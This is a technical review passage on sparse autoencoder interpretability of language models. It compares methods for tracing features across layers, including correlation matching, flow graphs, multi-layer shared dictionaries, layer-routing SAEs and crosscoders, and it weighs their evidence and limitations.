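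### Pairing latents by when they fire

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared activations instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with an SAE of 24,576 latents at each. For every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, more than six billion pairs in all, they computed four scores:

| Score | What it measures |
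|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two latents' strengths rise and fall together |
| Jaccard similarity | Of the tokens where at least one fires, the share where both do |
| Sufficiency | How often the later latent fires when the earlier one does |
| Necessity | How often the earlier latent fires when the later one does |

Some latents form long chains. One chain about panic runs from layer 0 to layer 5, and each latent in it correlates at 0.96 or higher with a latent in the next layer. The machine-written labels for these latents are much less consistent. A judge who saw only the labels might well think that some of them, such as "instances of the word 'panic'" and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis", describe different features.

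Sufficiency and necessity can reveal relationships other than identity, which one-to-one matching would force into single pairs. A layer-2 latent for mentions of Estonia almost never fires unless two layer-1 latents both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones, so it behaves roughly like a logical AND. In other cases a later latent fires whenever either of two earlier ones does, like an OR. Balcells and colleagues also found latents that become more specialised, such as one for "evidence" in several contexts at layer 2 that connects to one for evidence in court at layer 4.

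Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed on only if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. They found that more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to about 80% in the later layers. Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with matching improving with depth. The two studies used different models and SAEs, but the 0.95 cut-off may explain much of the disagreement.

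Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained two sets of SAEs on the same model, Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. For each latent in one set, they found the highest correlation with any latent in the other. The average was 0.81, which is a useful baseline. With a cut-off of 0.95, many features would thus seem to have disappeared even though the model was identical. When they inspected matched pairs across models, those with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on particular tokens, while complex features often scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly. If later layers hold more abstract features, their correlations will fall even if those features persist.

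Some of the disappearances in GPT-2 may still be real. Balcells and colleagues checked whether missing features were present in the next layer's residual stream but absent from its SAE. They took the part of the stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct and measured it along the missing latents' directions, but found no sign of the features. The features may have split, merged with others, or been removed by the model. They may also have changed direction, which this check could not detect because it used their old directions.

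Some high correlations will be accidental, because rare latents may fire together only a handful of times in 10 million tokens. Correlation was also only weakly related to causal effect. When Balcells and colleagues switched off an earlier latent, its partner often, but not always, changed as the correlation would suggest.

Cao and colleagues represent each latent by the tokens that activate it most, weighted by how strongly it fires. To compare a latent at layer 5 with one at layer 20, they look up the layer-20 vectors for both sets of tokens and compute the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of vectors would have to move to become the other. The two latents don't have to fire on exactly the same tokens to match. Two that fire on different French sentences can be close because the vectors of those sentences are close at layer 20. Cao and colleagues report better matches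 than methods based on decoder directions, both between neighbouring layers and over longer distances. The reliability of the distance depends on layer 20's geometry, and the method can treat two different features as the same if their typical tokens have similar vectors.

### Tracing where a feature comes from

If a latent has no good match in the previous layer, one would like to know what created it. To find out, Laptev and colleagues compare a latent at a layer's output with the latents of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They record the highest decoder cosine in each:

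| Match in the previous stream | Match in attention or the MLP | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature passed through unchanged |
| High | High | The layer modified an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity does not reveal the origin |

Repeating this from layer to layer gives a *flow graph* of a feature's history. Several latents can share a predecessor, so the graph can represent some splits that a one-to-one match would miss.

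A related method computes the virtual weight between two latents, which is the dot product eⱼ · dᵢ of the later latent j's encoder direction and the earlier latent i's decoder direction. This weight gives the direct effect of i on j's response per unit of i's strength, assuming that i's contribution reaches the later layer unchanged. A decoder cosine only shows whether the two latents write similar vectors. In the two-dimensional quotation example, both the decoder cosine and the virtual weight would be 0.

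Laptev and colleagues built flow graphs for Gemma 2 2B and checked which matched predecessors were active when a latent fired. The latents' origins were often unclear in layers 0 to 5, then stayed fairly stable until about layer 15. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share of latents had an active predecessor only in the previous layer's residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer had one only in the MLP. This suggests that the model creates fewer features in later layers and mostly carries existing ones forward. This agrees with the better late-layer matching in SAE Match, but both methods rely on decoder directions in the same model and could share errors. Across all layers, the most common case was a latent with no active predecessor, which may mean that the match was wrong or that the latent fired sporadically.

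One graph starts from a latent for particle physics at layer 24 and works backwards. The matched latents have labels related to particle physics back to layer 7. At layer 7, the best match in the previous stream has a cosine of only 0.30, while a latent in the MLP output has 0.82, so the MLP probably supplied most of the feature's direction. At layer 17, the MLP seems to add content about gauge theories to the existing feature. Before layer 7, the chain becomes less convincing. It ends at layer 0 in a latent labelled as neglect or care in family relationships, which suggests that the method returned the nearest available direction. The consistent labels in the later layers do not prove that the chain follows a single feature, because "terms related to particle physics" could describe several.

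Laptev and colleagues also tested whether the links were causal by removing a predecessor from the stream and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine worked better than removing a random one of the top five. When a latent had predecessors in both the stream and a component, removing only one often left it active. Some latents stayed active even with all their identified predecessors removed, so the graphs omit some of the causes.

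Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how much a cosine threshold would miss. They looked for triples in which a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the MLP output jointly predict a latent in the next layer's residual stream. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the later latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples met this criterion. In 88.0% of them, neither earlier latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. The figure was 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

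A high cosine still helped predict a strong effect. In Pythia, about 70% of triples had a strong effect when the MLP latent's cosine with the later latent was at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. The threshold for a strong effect may also be fairly low. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across all tokens, so losing a fifth of its strength would be enough. More importantly, a latent can cause another without being the same feature. The results are therefore evidence against using decoder cosines as a complete map of causes, but weaker evidence about whether cosines can identify features that persist.

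Researchers can also use flow graphs to choose which latents to change when steering. Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress scientific concepts in Gemma's continuations of a sentence about theoretical physics. They started with ten latents, added related ones from the flow graphs, and had another language model rate the text for topic and coherence. Reducing related latents across several layers worked better than reducing the original ten alone, and it depended less on the exact strength of the intervention. This is some evidence that the matches are correct, but changing more latents might have helped even if some matches were wrong, and the test covered only one theme and one prompt. When they promoted a theme instead, steering at several layers usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

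### Seeds, splits and forced pairs

Some mismatches come from the dictionaries rather than the model, as the 0.81 average between random seeds shows. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder directions and activations can disagree completely, as in the two-dimensional examples. This can happen even when both SAEs are at the same place in a model and reconstruct every vector perfectly.

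Suvorikova and colleagues also work out how splitting affects an activation score. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for French text, and another has four latents that divide the same tokens among themselves, with the same strengths and decoder direction. The cosine similarity between the original latent's strengths across tokens and those of one of the four is the square root of that latent's share of the total squared strength. If the shares are equal, each similarity is √(1/4) = 0.5. A latent would need about 90% of the total to reach 0.95. For latents that fire rarely, Pearson correlation is nearly the same as this cosine, so most split features would fall below the cut-off that Balcells and colleagues used and be counted as gone.

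*Absorption* causes a similar problem. One SAE might have a latent that fires on all French text, while another has a general French latent and a separate one for French legal text. In the second SAE, the legal latent fires instead of the general one on French legal text, even though the model still represents the language there.

One-to-one matching handles both cases badly. If two latents at layer 10 merge into one at layer 11, only one of them can be matched to the merged latent. The other must be matched to one of the remaining latents, which may displace a correct match elsewhere. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match. Running the assignment once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions does not reliably expose the false pairs. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two assignments can agree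 on many pairs while far fewer are strongly aligned, because agreement only means that the same partner was the best available in both.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace the strict pairing with a transport plan. Each latent receives a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The plan moves this weight to the other dictionary with the least total mismatch, and can divide it among several latents. In the French example, each of the four parts would receive a quarter of the original latent's weight. They developed the method for SAEs at the same location, but its activation-based version does not compare directions, so one could in principle apply it between layers. The plan would still assign all of a latent's weight even if the other dictionary had no good match, so one would need to check the mismatch of each pair before calling the latents the same.

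Running the same procedure on two SAEs trained on a single layer with different seeds gives a baseline for any matching score. If 60% of latents have a match in this baseline and 55% have one in the next layer, there is little evidence that the model changed much between layers. Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs with similar effects rose between layers 6 and 11, even though each comparison was between SAEs from the same layer. A rise in matching quality with depth can therefore come partly from the dictionaries becoming more reproducible.

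### Starting from a neighbour's dictionary

One way to reduce these arbitrary differences is to start training one SAE from another's weights. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, trained an SAE on each layer of Pythia-160M and tried each one, unchanged, on the other layers. The SAEs transferred partially to neighbouring layers, and did better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. They then used each SAE's weights to start training an SAE for a neighbouring layer. After 100 million tokens of further training, a tenth of what the original SAEs used, the new SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained from scratch, or better. Starting from the later layer's SAE worked best.

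Many latents kept their number and meaning after this further training, particularly the most interpretable ones. That makes matching easy, since latent 500 in one SAE can be compared directly with latent 500 in the next. But some of the continuity may come from the shared starting point. The original latents already reconstruct the neighbouring layer fairly well, so a short training run is unlikely to replace them, even if training from scratch would have found a different set. In deeper layers, the new SAEs' directions became less similar to those of SAEs trained from scratch. A latent keeping its number is therefore good evidence that its direction remains useful in the next layer, but weaker evidence that the model uses it as the same feature there.

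### Training each layer's code to predict the next

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) builds the connection between layers into the training objective. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, but the decoder predicts the next layer's vector instead of reconstructing its own layer's. In the first of two training phases, each layer uses 64 active latents. All but the last layer learn to predict the next layer's vector, and the last learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

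The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the last layer. At layer t, the encoder produces a sparse code z(t), and the decoder turns it into a predicted vector for layer t+1. The next layer's encoder, which is now frozen, converts that prediction into a predicted code ẑ(t+1). Training minimises

‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

where z(t+1) is the code that the same encoder gives for the model's actual vector at that layer. Latents at layer t thus learn to predict which latents will be active next, and how strongly. Layers can still have different features, because nothing requires latent i to predict latent i.

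Kaneko and colleagues compared this method with seven others on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-2B. To measure correspondence, they multiplied each layer's decoder directions by the next layer's encoder directions, then calculated the share of each latent's total connection strength that went to its five strongest targets. They also tested how well a linear map predicts the next layer's encoder responses from the current layer's, before the weaker responses are set to zero. They measured this by R², the share of variance that the map predicts. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large. Causal importance is the extra change in the model's output when the researchers remove the strongest active latents, averaged over removing 1, 2, 4 and 8 of them. The output-trained SAE is also trained to preserve the model's predictions, and the crosscoder reads several layers at once.

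| Method | Share to top five targets | R² | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.231 | 0.313 | 0.089 |
| Output-trained SAE | 0.327 | 0.345 | 0.191 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.175 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.286 | 0.079 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.600 | 0.229 |

Kaneko and colleagues point out that the correspondence scores overlap with what the method trains for, so a high score mainly confirms that training worked. In one control, they trained an unrestricted map directly from one layer's code to the next. Its top-five share averaged 0.766 over the eight models, well above the 0.537 of the sparse-to-sparse method, but its R² was only 0.309, slightly below the 0.323 they got by using the current layer's vector as the prediction for the next. Connections can therefore be concentrated even when the codes match poorly. Ordinary SAEs also have an average R²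 of about 0.31, so their apparent correspondence may reflect little more than the similarity of neighbouring vectors.

The gain seems to come from predicting sparse codes and not just from extra training. Kaneko and colleagues trained another copy through the same second phase but kept the original target, the next layer's full vector. That copy had a top-five share of 0.314 and an R² of 0.374. The sparse target slightly increased the error in the predicted vector, from 13.7% to 14.2% of the variance.

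The ablation results depend less on the training objective. On average across the eight models, removing the strongest latents changed the output more for the sparse-to-sparse method (0.216) than for the output-trained SAE (0.185), although Pythia-160M was an exception. In GPT-2 Large, removing the strongest latents had about 1.5 times the effect of removing other active latents of similar activation size. These experiments show that the latents affect the output, but they do not test whether two matched latents have the same effect.

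Chains traced along the strongest connections in GPT-2 Large took several forms. A latent for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", persisted from layer 14 to layer 17, and its main successor received 27–31% of its connection strength at each step. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Separate latents for attribution merged, and a latent for local syntax faded as its strongest connection fell from 17% to 7%. Across 20 chains, the strongest successor received 24–28% of the connection strength at each step, compared with 15–17% for the output-trained SAE. Even in chains that look clear, most of a latent's connection strength lies outside the chain.

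In a small test, one language model described 50 latents per method and their strongest targets. Another, which was not told the method, judged whether each pair expressed the same concept. It found that 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs did, compared with 48% of the output-trained SAE's pairs and 2% of random pairs. These judgments have the same weaknesses as the Gemma 2 verdicts, but the low rate for random pairs shows that the judge did not accept every vague resemblance. The training objective also favours latents whose successors are easy to predict, so we cannot use these chains to estimate what fraction of the model's own features persist.

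The shared encoder, which had a separate decoder for each layer, scored among the worst throughout. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a single encoder has to compromise between layers that represent information differently. Giving latents the same number at every layer was evidently not enough to make them correspond, although the top-five share measures only how concentrated a latent's connections are. It does not check whether latent i connects to latent i in another layer, and that match is the main reason to share an encoder. The result also does not show how well a dictionary would do if its decoder directions were shared too.

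## Fitting one dictionary to all layers

The shared encoder that Kaneko and colleagues tested still had a separate decoder for each layer, so a latent could stand for a different direction at each one. The strictest test of whether features stay the same uses one dictionary for all layers, with each latent's encoder and decoder directions fixed throughout. If features keep their directions, this dictionary should reconstruct every layer well, and a latent that becomes active on a token should stay active at later layers until the model removes the feature.

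### A single dictionary for BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, fitted one dictionary to all 12 layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pooled the vectors from every layer and approximated each one as

x ≈ Φα, with no entry of α below 0

The columns of Φ are the dictionary's directions, and α holds their strengths, most of which are zero. An optimisation procedure, rather than an encoder, finds α separately for each vector.

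Yun and colleagues averaged each direction's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer to see where the direction matters. The averages changed smoothly with depth. Directions for word meanings peaked early and then declined, while most of those that peaked after layer 6 represented phrase or sentence patterns. They concluded that the model carries an early feature to the end, with less and less weight as other features join it. But the 1,000 strongest tokens can differ between layers, so a smooth curve does not show that the feature persists on any particular token.

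Their examples also show that a direction's content can change between layers. At layer 0, one direction responds to the word "left" in any sense. By layer 2 most of its strongest examples use "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country", and by layer 4 all of them do. The strength of this one direction at layer 4 distinguishes the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another direction responds to brackets and numbers more generally at layers 4 and 6, but at layer 8 it responds to measurements with a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". Each of these is one feature if we identify features by their direction, but if we identify them by the inputs that activate them, the early and late versions are different features, or at best an unfinished and a finished version of the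 same one.

### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson and colleagues replaced the optimisation procedure with a TopK SAE and treated the vector at each layer as a separate training example. A billion tokens of text passing through a 12-layer model thus gives 12 billion examples, and the SAE receives no label saying which layer an example came from. They standardised the vectors to zero mean and unit variance, kept the 32 strongest latents for each, and minimised

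‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

which is the fraction of the variance that the reconstruction misses. Without the division, the layers with the longest vectors would dominate training. A small extra term trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct some of the remaining error. The method saves no computation, since it costs about as much as training a separate SAE for every layer on the same text. Its advantage is that latent 500 means the same direction everywhere, so no matching is necessary.

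They first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long vector, but gave this up because a single set of latents would then describe all the layers at once, with no way to see at which layer a latent was active.

The shared dictionary reconstructed the layers of Pythia-70M, the smallest model, almost as well as SAEs trained on each layer separately:

| Layer | Unexplained variance, separate SAE | Unexplained variance, shared SAE | Cross-entropy increase, separate SAE | Cross-entropy increase, shared SAE |
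|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.542 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.369 | 0.432 |

The comparison leaves out the last layer, whose vectors encode the next-token prediction and probably have a different structure.

These scores do not show that the layers share features, because the shared SAE could have scored well by learning a separate set of latents for each layer. It had 32,768 latents for a six-layer model, or more than 5,000 per layer. The SAE trained on layer 0 left 38% of the variance unexplained at layer 1 and 68% at layer 4, so a dictionary that suits one layer can fit the next one poorly.

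The shared SAE worked less well on larger models from other families. Across Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, it left 8–11% of the variance unexplained and raised cross-entropy by 0.40–0.57. In Llama 3.2 3B, it left 30% unexplained, though cross-entropy rose by only 0.35. In Gemma 2 2B, it left 21% unexplained and raised cross-entropy by 1.48, even after 2.5 times as much training.

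### Measuring how far a latent spreads over the layers

To find out whether latents are really shared, Lawson and colleagues treated the layer at which a latent fires as a random variable. If f(t, l) is the latent's strength on token t at layer l, the probability of layer l is

P(l | t) = f(t, l) / Σₘ f(t, m)

where the sum runs over all layers m. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer on that token, and grows as its activity spreads. One can also pool all the tokens on which the latent fires, counting each equally, and compute the variance again. The two are related by

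pooled variance = average variance within a token + variance of the tokens' mean layers

Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another. The pooled mean is layer 6 and the pooled variance is ((3 − 6)² + (9 − 6)²)/2 = 9. The variance within each token is 0, so all of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the tokens. A second latent that fires equally at layers 3 and 9 on both tokens also has a pooled variance of 9, but its variance within each token is 9 as well. The two latents look identical in a plot that pools tokens, although only the second is active at two layers for the same token.

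Averaged over latents, the pooled variance was 54–88% of the variance of all the activity in the model, and this share broadly rose with model size. The share would be 0% if every latent fired at only one layer, and 100% if the average latent were spread across layers as widely as the activity as a whole. Only about 1–10% of a latent's pooled variance came from within single tokens, so most latents fire at many layers across a large sample of text but at few layers on any one token.

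"Few" layers can mean more than one. In a 12-layer model, activity spread evenly over the layers has a variance of about 11.9. If a latent's pooled variance is 70% of that, a within-token share of 1% corresponds to 91% of its activity at one layer and 9% at the next, while a share of 10% corresponds to roughly equal activity at three neighbouring layers. The upper end of the range is therefore compatible with features that persist for a few layers, but not with features that persist through most of the model.

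The finding about pooled tokens also depends on the measure. A larger dictionary raised the pooled variance, but a typical latent was regularly active at fewer layers. Variance depends on how far apart the active layers are, so a latent active at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4.

Lawson and colleagues then repeated the analysis on vectors aligned with the tuned lens, expecting latents to be active at more layers, but the results changed little overall. Activity spread out a little for single tokens, but when they pooled tokens, the share of the total variance fell to 37–41% across the dictionary sizes they tried. Some of the apparent gain within tokens arises because the within-token share is a fraction of the pooled variance, so it rises when the pooled variance falls.

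It is unclear why alignment made latents less shared across the sample. One possible reason is that each lens also adds its own constant vector, which could help the SAE distinguish the layers. The effect on the model's predictions was also inconsistent. With the lens, replacing a layer's vectors raised cross-entropy by 0.83 in Pythia-410M, twice as much as without it, but slightly lowered it in Pythia-160M.

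### Sharing a dictionary among neighbouring layers

A less strict test is to share one dictionary only among similar layers. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the average angle between a token's vectors at each pair of layers in three Pythia models, leaving out the last layer. They divided the angle by 180 degrees, so 0 means the same direction and 0.5 a right angle. The most distant layers scored 0.45 to 0.48. They then grouped the layers by this angle and trained one SAE per group, for every possible number of groups.

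A single SAE for all layers gave the worst reconstruction and the largest increase in cross-entropy. Quality fell faster once the largest distance within a group of layers, averaged over the groups, exceeded about 0.2, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.81. Staying below that limit required five pairs of layers and one layer on its own in Pythia-160M, and groups of two to four layers in the two larger models. Sharing an SAE within each of these groups cut computation by 43–54% and raised unexplained variance by only about 0.015.

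Differences in training budget and dictionary size may explain why a single SAE did poorly here but well for Lawson and colleagues. Ghilardi and colleagues trained every SAE on a billion vectors, however many layers it covered. Lawson and colleagues trained their shared SAE on a billion vectors from each layer and gave it four times as many latents relative to the size of the model. A dictionary can apparently cover all the layers if it is large enough and trained for long enough, as we would expect if it has to learn many latents that are useful at only a few layers.

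Across a million tokens, latents in the grouped SAEs were typically most active at one layer and also active at neighbouring layers, more so in larger models. These plots pool tokens, so they do not show whether a latent stays active from one layer to the next on the same token.

*ReSAE* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes what the layers share. It fits a linear map (plus a constant) from an earlier layer's vectors to a later layer's, then trains the later SAE only on the part the map doesn't predict. These SAEs explain less of the variance but preserve the model's predictions better when reconstructions replace the vectors at several layers at once. With ordinary SAEs, the same information appears in several dictionaries, and replacing all the layers together can duplicate or cancel it. This result is evidence that the layers share information, but not that features keep their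 directions.

### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE also trains one dictionary on several layers, but it encodes the vector from only one layer for each token. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to layers 3 to 11 of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A small router adds up the token's vectors from these nine layers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. RouteSAE then picks the layer with the highest weight, multiplies its vector by that weight, and passes the result to a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents. The router and the SAE train together to minimise the SAE's reconstruction error.

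Shi and colleagues report that RouteSAE, with 64 active latents, found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs and had a 22.3% higher interpretability score, as judged by GPT-4o. It found over 4,000 such features, compared with over 3,000 for a TopK SAE trained on layer 11. Its normalised reconstruction error was slightly higher (about 0.18 compared with 0.15), but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the methods reconstruct different vectors. Much of the gain may come simply from mixing layers, since a version that ignored the router and weighted all layers equally sometimes found more features than RouteSAE. That version also beat the TopK SAE on interpretability, but it did not beat RouteSAE.

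A later comparison did not reproduce the gain in features. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained RouteSAE on the same model and layers and got 2,784 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for the TopK SAE. The router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. They argue that training for reconstruction favours whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues had reported that the router's weights were spread over the layers and were highest at the shallow and deep ends. Both observations could be correct, because layer 3 can have the highest weight on almost every token by only a small margin. However, Zeng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and may have tuned it less carefully than its creators did.

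Zeng and colleagues' own method, ScopeSAE, selects the layer with the largest estimated influence on the prediction. For each layer, they multiply the token's vector by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, which estimates how much that log-probability would drop if the vector were set to zero. The choices were spread over all nine layers, with 15.4% at layer 3, 17.8% at layer 11 and about 8–10% at each layer in between.

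With 64 active latents, putting ScopeSAE's reconstruction back into the model lowered cross-entropy by 0.20. Lawson and colleagues had already found a smaller drop with their tuned-lens dictionary, although Zeng and colleagues believe no one had seen this in SAEs before. In both cases the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, so a lower cross-entropy does not make the reconstruction more faithful to what the model represents.

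Neither RouteSAE nor ScopeSAE can show whether a feature persists across layers, because the dictionary never receives more than one layer for the same token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not yet suited to finding features that extend over several layers. ScopeSAE can still show whether a latent appears at different layers on different tokens. Zeng and colleagues examined 100 latents. For 87 of them, all the selected vectors came from a single layer, and for 95, at least 80% did. Lawson and colleagues, by contrast, found latents spread widely across layers.

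### Why the active layer changes from token to token

The multi-layer SAE's results have several possible explanations. Lawson and colleagues attribute them mainly to **direction drift**, in which a feature persists but its direction changes across layers, so that one latent stops matching it and another starts. This would explain why latents fire at so few layers on a single token. But if a feature had the same direction at layer 3 for every token, and the same new direction at layer 9, each latent would match it at the same depth every time, and the pooled variance would be low too. Drift can explain both the narrow range of layers on a single token and the higher pooled variance only if features change direction at different depths on different tokens, or if unrelated features use the same direction at different layers.

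The cosines between decoder directions are also evidence against gradual drift. If a feature turned slowly and different latents represented it along the way, the dictionary should contain many pairs of fairly similar directions. Lawson and colleagues found that the average cosine between each latent in Pythia-70M and its most similar other latent was 0.275, compared with about 0.18 for the same number of random directions. Most latents therefore have no other latent close enough to represent the same feature after a small turn.

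Tokens may instead **reach the same stage of processing at different depths**. The model might need two layers to work out the meaning of a common word, but six for a rare name split into four tokens. A latent for a short stage would then fire at few layers on each token but at many layers across a sample, which fits both variance results. Most of ScopeSAE's latents stay at one layer even though the selected layer varies widely between tokens, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is limited because ScopeSAE covers only the most influential layer, and a latent could be active at others.

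Faint activations might explain some of the difference between the two studies. The variance calculation scales each token's activity to sum to 1, so a faint activation at an unusual layer counts as much as a strong one elsewhere. Faint activations are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because latents are also spread over many layers in the plots of total activation, where strong activations count for more.

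**Competition for the TopK slots** could also make latents switch off. If the dictionary contains near-copies of a latent, each suited to a different layer, using two at once would waste a slot, so training could make them fire at different depths. Lawson and colleagues checked for near-copies by comparing the trained dictionaries with an artificial one that contained a noisy copy of each direction for every layer. The artificial dictionary had a clear cluster of pairs with cosines around 0.5. The trained dictionaries had few pairs that similar, so near-copies cannot explain most of the pattern.

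A latent can fall out of the top K even without a near-copy. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a feature whose contribution stays the same length becomes weaker after standardisation. If its latent drops from 30th to 35th place, a TopK SAE with K = 32 sets it to zero, even though the feature is still in the stream, in the same direction. This would reduce the number of layers at which a latent is active on each token, but by itself it does not explain why the latent first activates at different layers on different tokens.

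The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Direction drift | On tokens where a latent has just switched off, a direction fitted afresh at the new layer still picks out the same tokens, but points elsewhere |
| Different depths for different tokens | A latent's examples have the same meaning at every layer, and tokens that activate one latent late also activate others late |
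| Near-copies | Removing the active latent brings back a similar one that had been silent |
| Loss of a TopK slot | The latent's response before the TopK step declines gradually and does not drop suddenly |
| Unrelated features using one direction | A latent's examples have different meanings at different layers |

The easiest way to check whether a latent keeps its meaning is to read its strongest examples separately at each layer. Yun and colleagues did this for a few directions in BERT and found that the examples from early and late layers could differ. The variance measures cannot detect such a change because they only record the layers at which a latent fires, not the text that activates it.

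## Training a crosscoder and reading its features

Lawson and colleagues found that each latent tended to be active at only a few layers on any one token. One possible reason is that features change direction with depth, while a dictionary shared across layers gives each latent one fixed direction. A crosscoder removes that restriction by giving each latent a single strength per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, in a research note that they ask readers to treat like results presented at a lab meeting. Later work casts doubt on the interpretation of some of those results.

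### How a crosscoder works

To compute the strength of latent i on a token, the crosscoder takes the token's vector h(l) at every layer, multiplies each by that layer's own encoder direction, and adds the results:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ eᵢ(l) · h(l) + bᵢ)

It uses the same strengths to rebuild every layer, but with different decoder directions:

ĥ(l) = b(l) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(l)

Training minimises the following loss, in the form given by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

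Σₗ ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖

With only one layer, this is the loss of an ordinary SAE. Lindsey and colleagues first rescaled the vectors so that each layer would count about equally.

In the two-dimensional quotation example, the feature points along (1,0) at layer 1 and along (0,1) at layer 2. A shared dictionary needs two latents for it, but a crosscoder needs only one, with those two decoder directions. Its encoder directions could be (½,0) and (0,½). On a token where the feature has strength 2, each layer contributes 1 to the latent's activation, so the activation is 2 and the decoders rebuild both vectors exactly. Encoder directions of (1,0) and (0,0) would work equally well, because the loss doesn't reward reading from both layers. A latent can therefore have large decoder norms at every layer while its activation depends on very few layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues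 (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that about two layers is typical, using a measure they call functional coherence.

### Why the penalty adds up the decoder norms

The norm of dᵢ(l) is the length of the vector that latent i adds to layer l per unit of strength. The penalty sums these norms over the layers. An alternative is to concatenate a latent's decoder directions into one long vector and use its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared norms. For a latent with norm 1 at each of four layers, the sum of the norms is 4 and the length of the concatenated vector is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2.

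Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. If four SAEs each represent this feature with a latent of norm 1, their penalties total 4 for the same strength. Using the joint length would halve the crosscoder's penalty merely because it treats the four latents as one.

The sum is also better at revealing features that belong to particular layers. Suppose a latent has norm 1 at one layer and 0.1 at another. The smaller norm adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the joint length, so under the joint length a latent can have small norms at many layers with almost no added penalty. Lindsey and colleagues still suggest the joint length for anyone who needs neither layer-specific features nor a comparison with SAEs, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents over the whole model.

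Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sum has its own drawbacks. They trained crosscoders on one layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The loss has the same form whether the vectors come from two models or from several layers, so the drawbacks should also apply to crosscoders trained across layers. For example, the penalty can push a decoder norm to zero where the feature is present but weak.

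The other is that the penalty doesn't favor merging latents. One latent with norm 1 at each of four layers adds 4 to the penalty, and so do four latents that fire together and each have norm 1 at a single layer. Merging helps mainly because the dictionary has a limited number of latents. A crosscoder with more latents than it needs could therefore split a persistent feature into one latent per layer.

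In the experiment on Gemma, the crosscoder with the summed penalty assigned 3,176 latents to the chat model alone, but most of them represented something also present in the base model. A second crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK, largely avoided this problem. BatchTopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. It counts an active latent once however many decoders the latent uses, so it favours one shared latent over separate ones. Minder and colleagues note that it selects a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of two models over one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. So how widely features appear to spread across layers depends partly on the sparsity rule.

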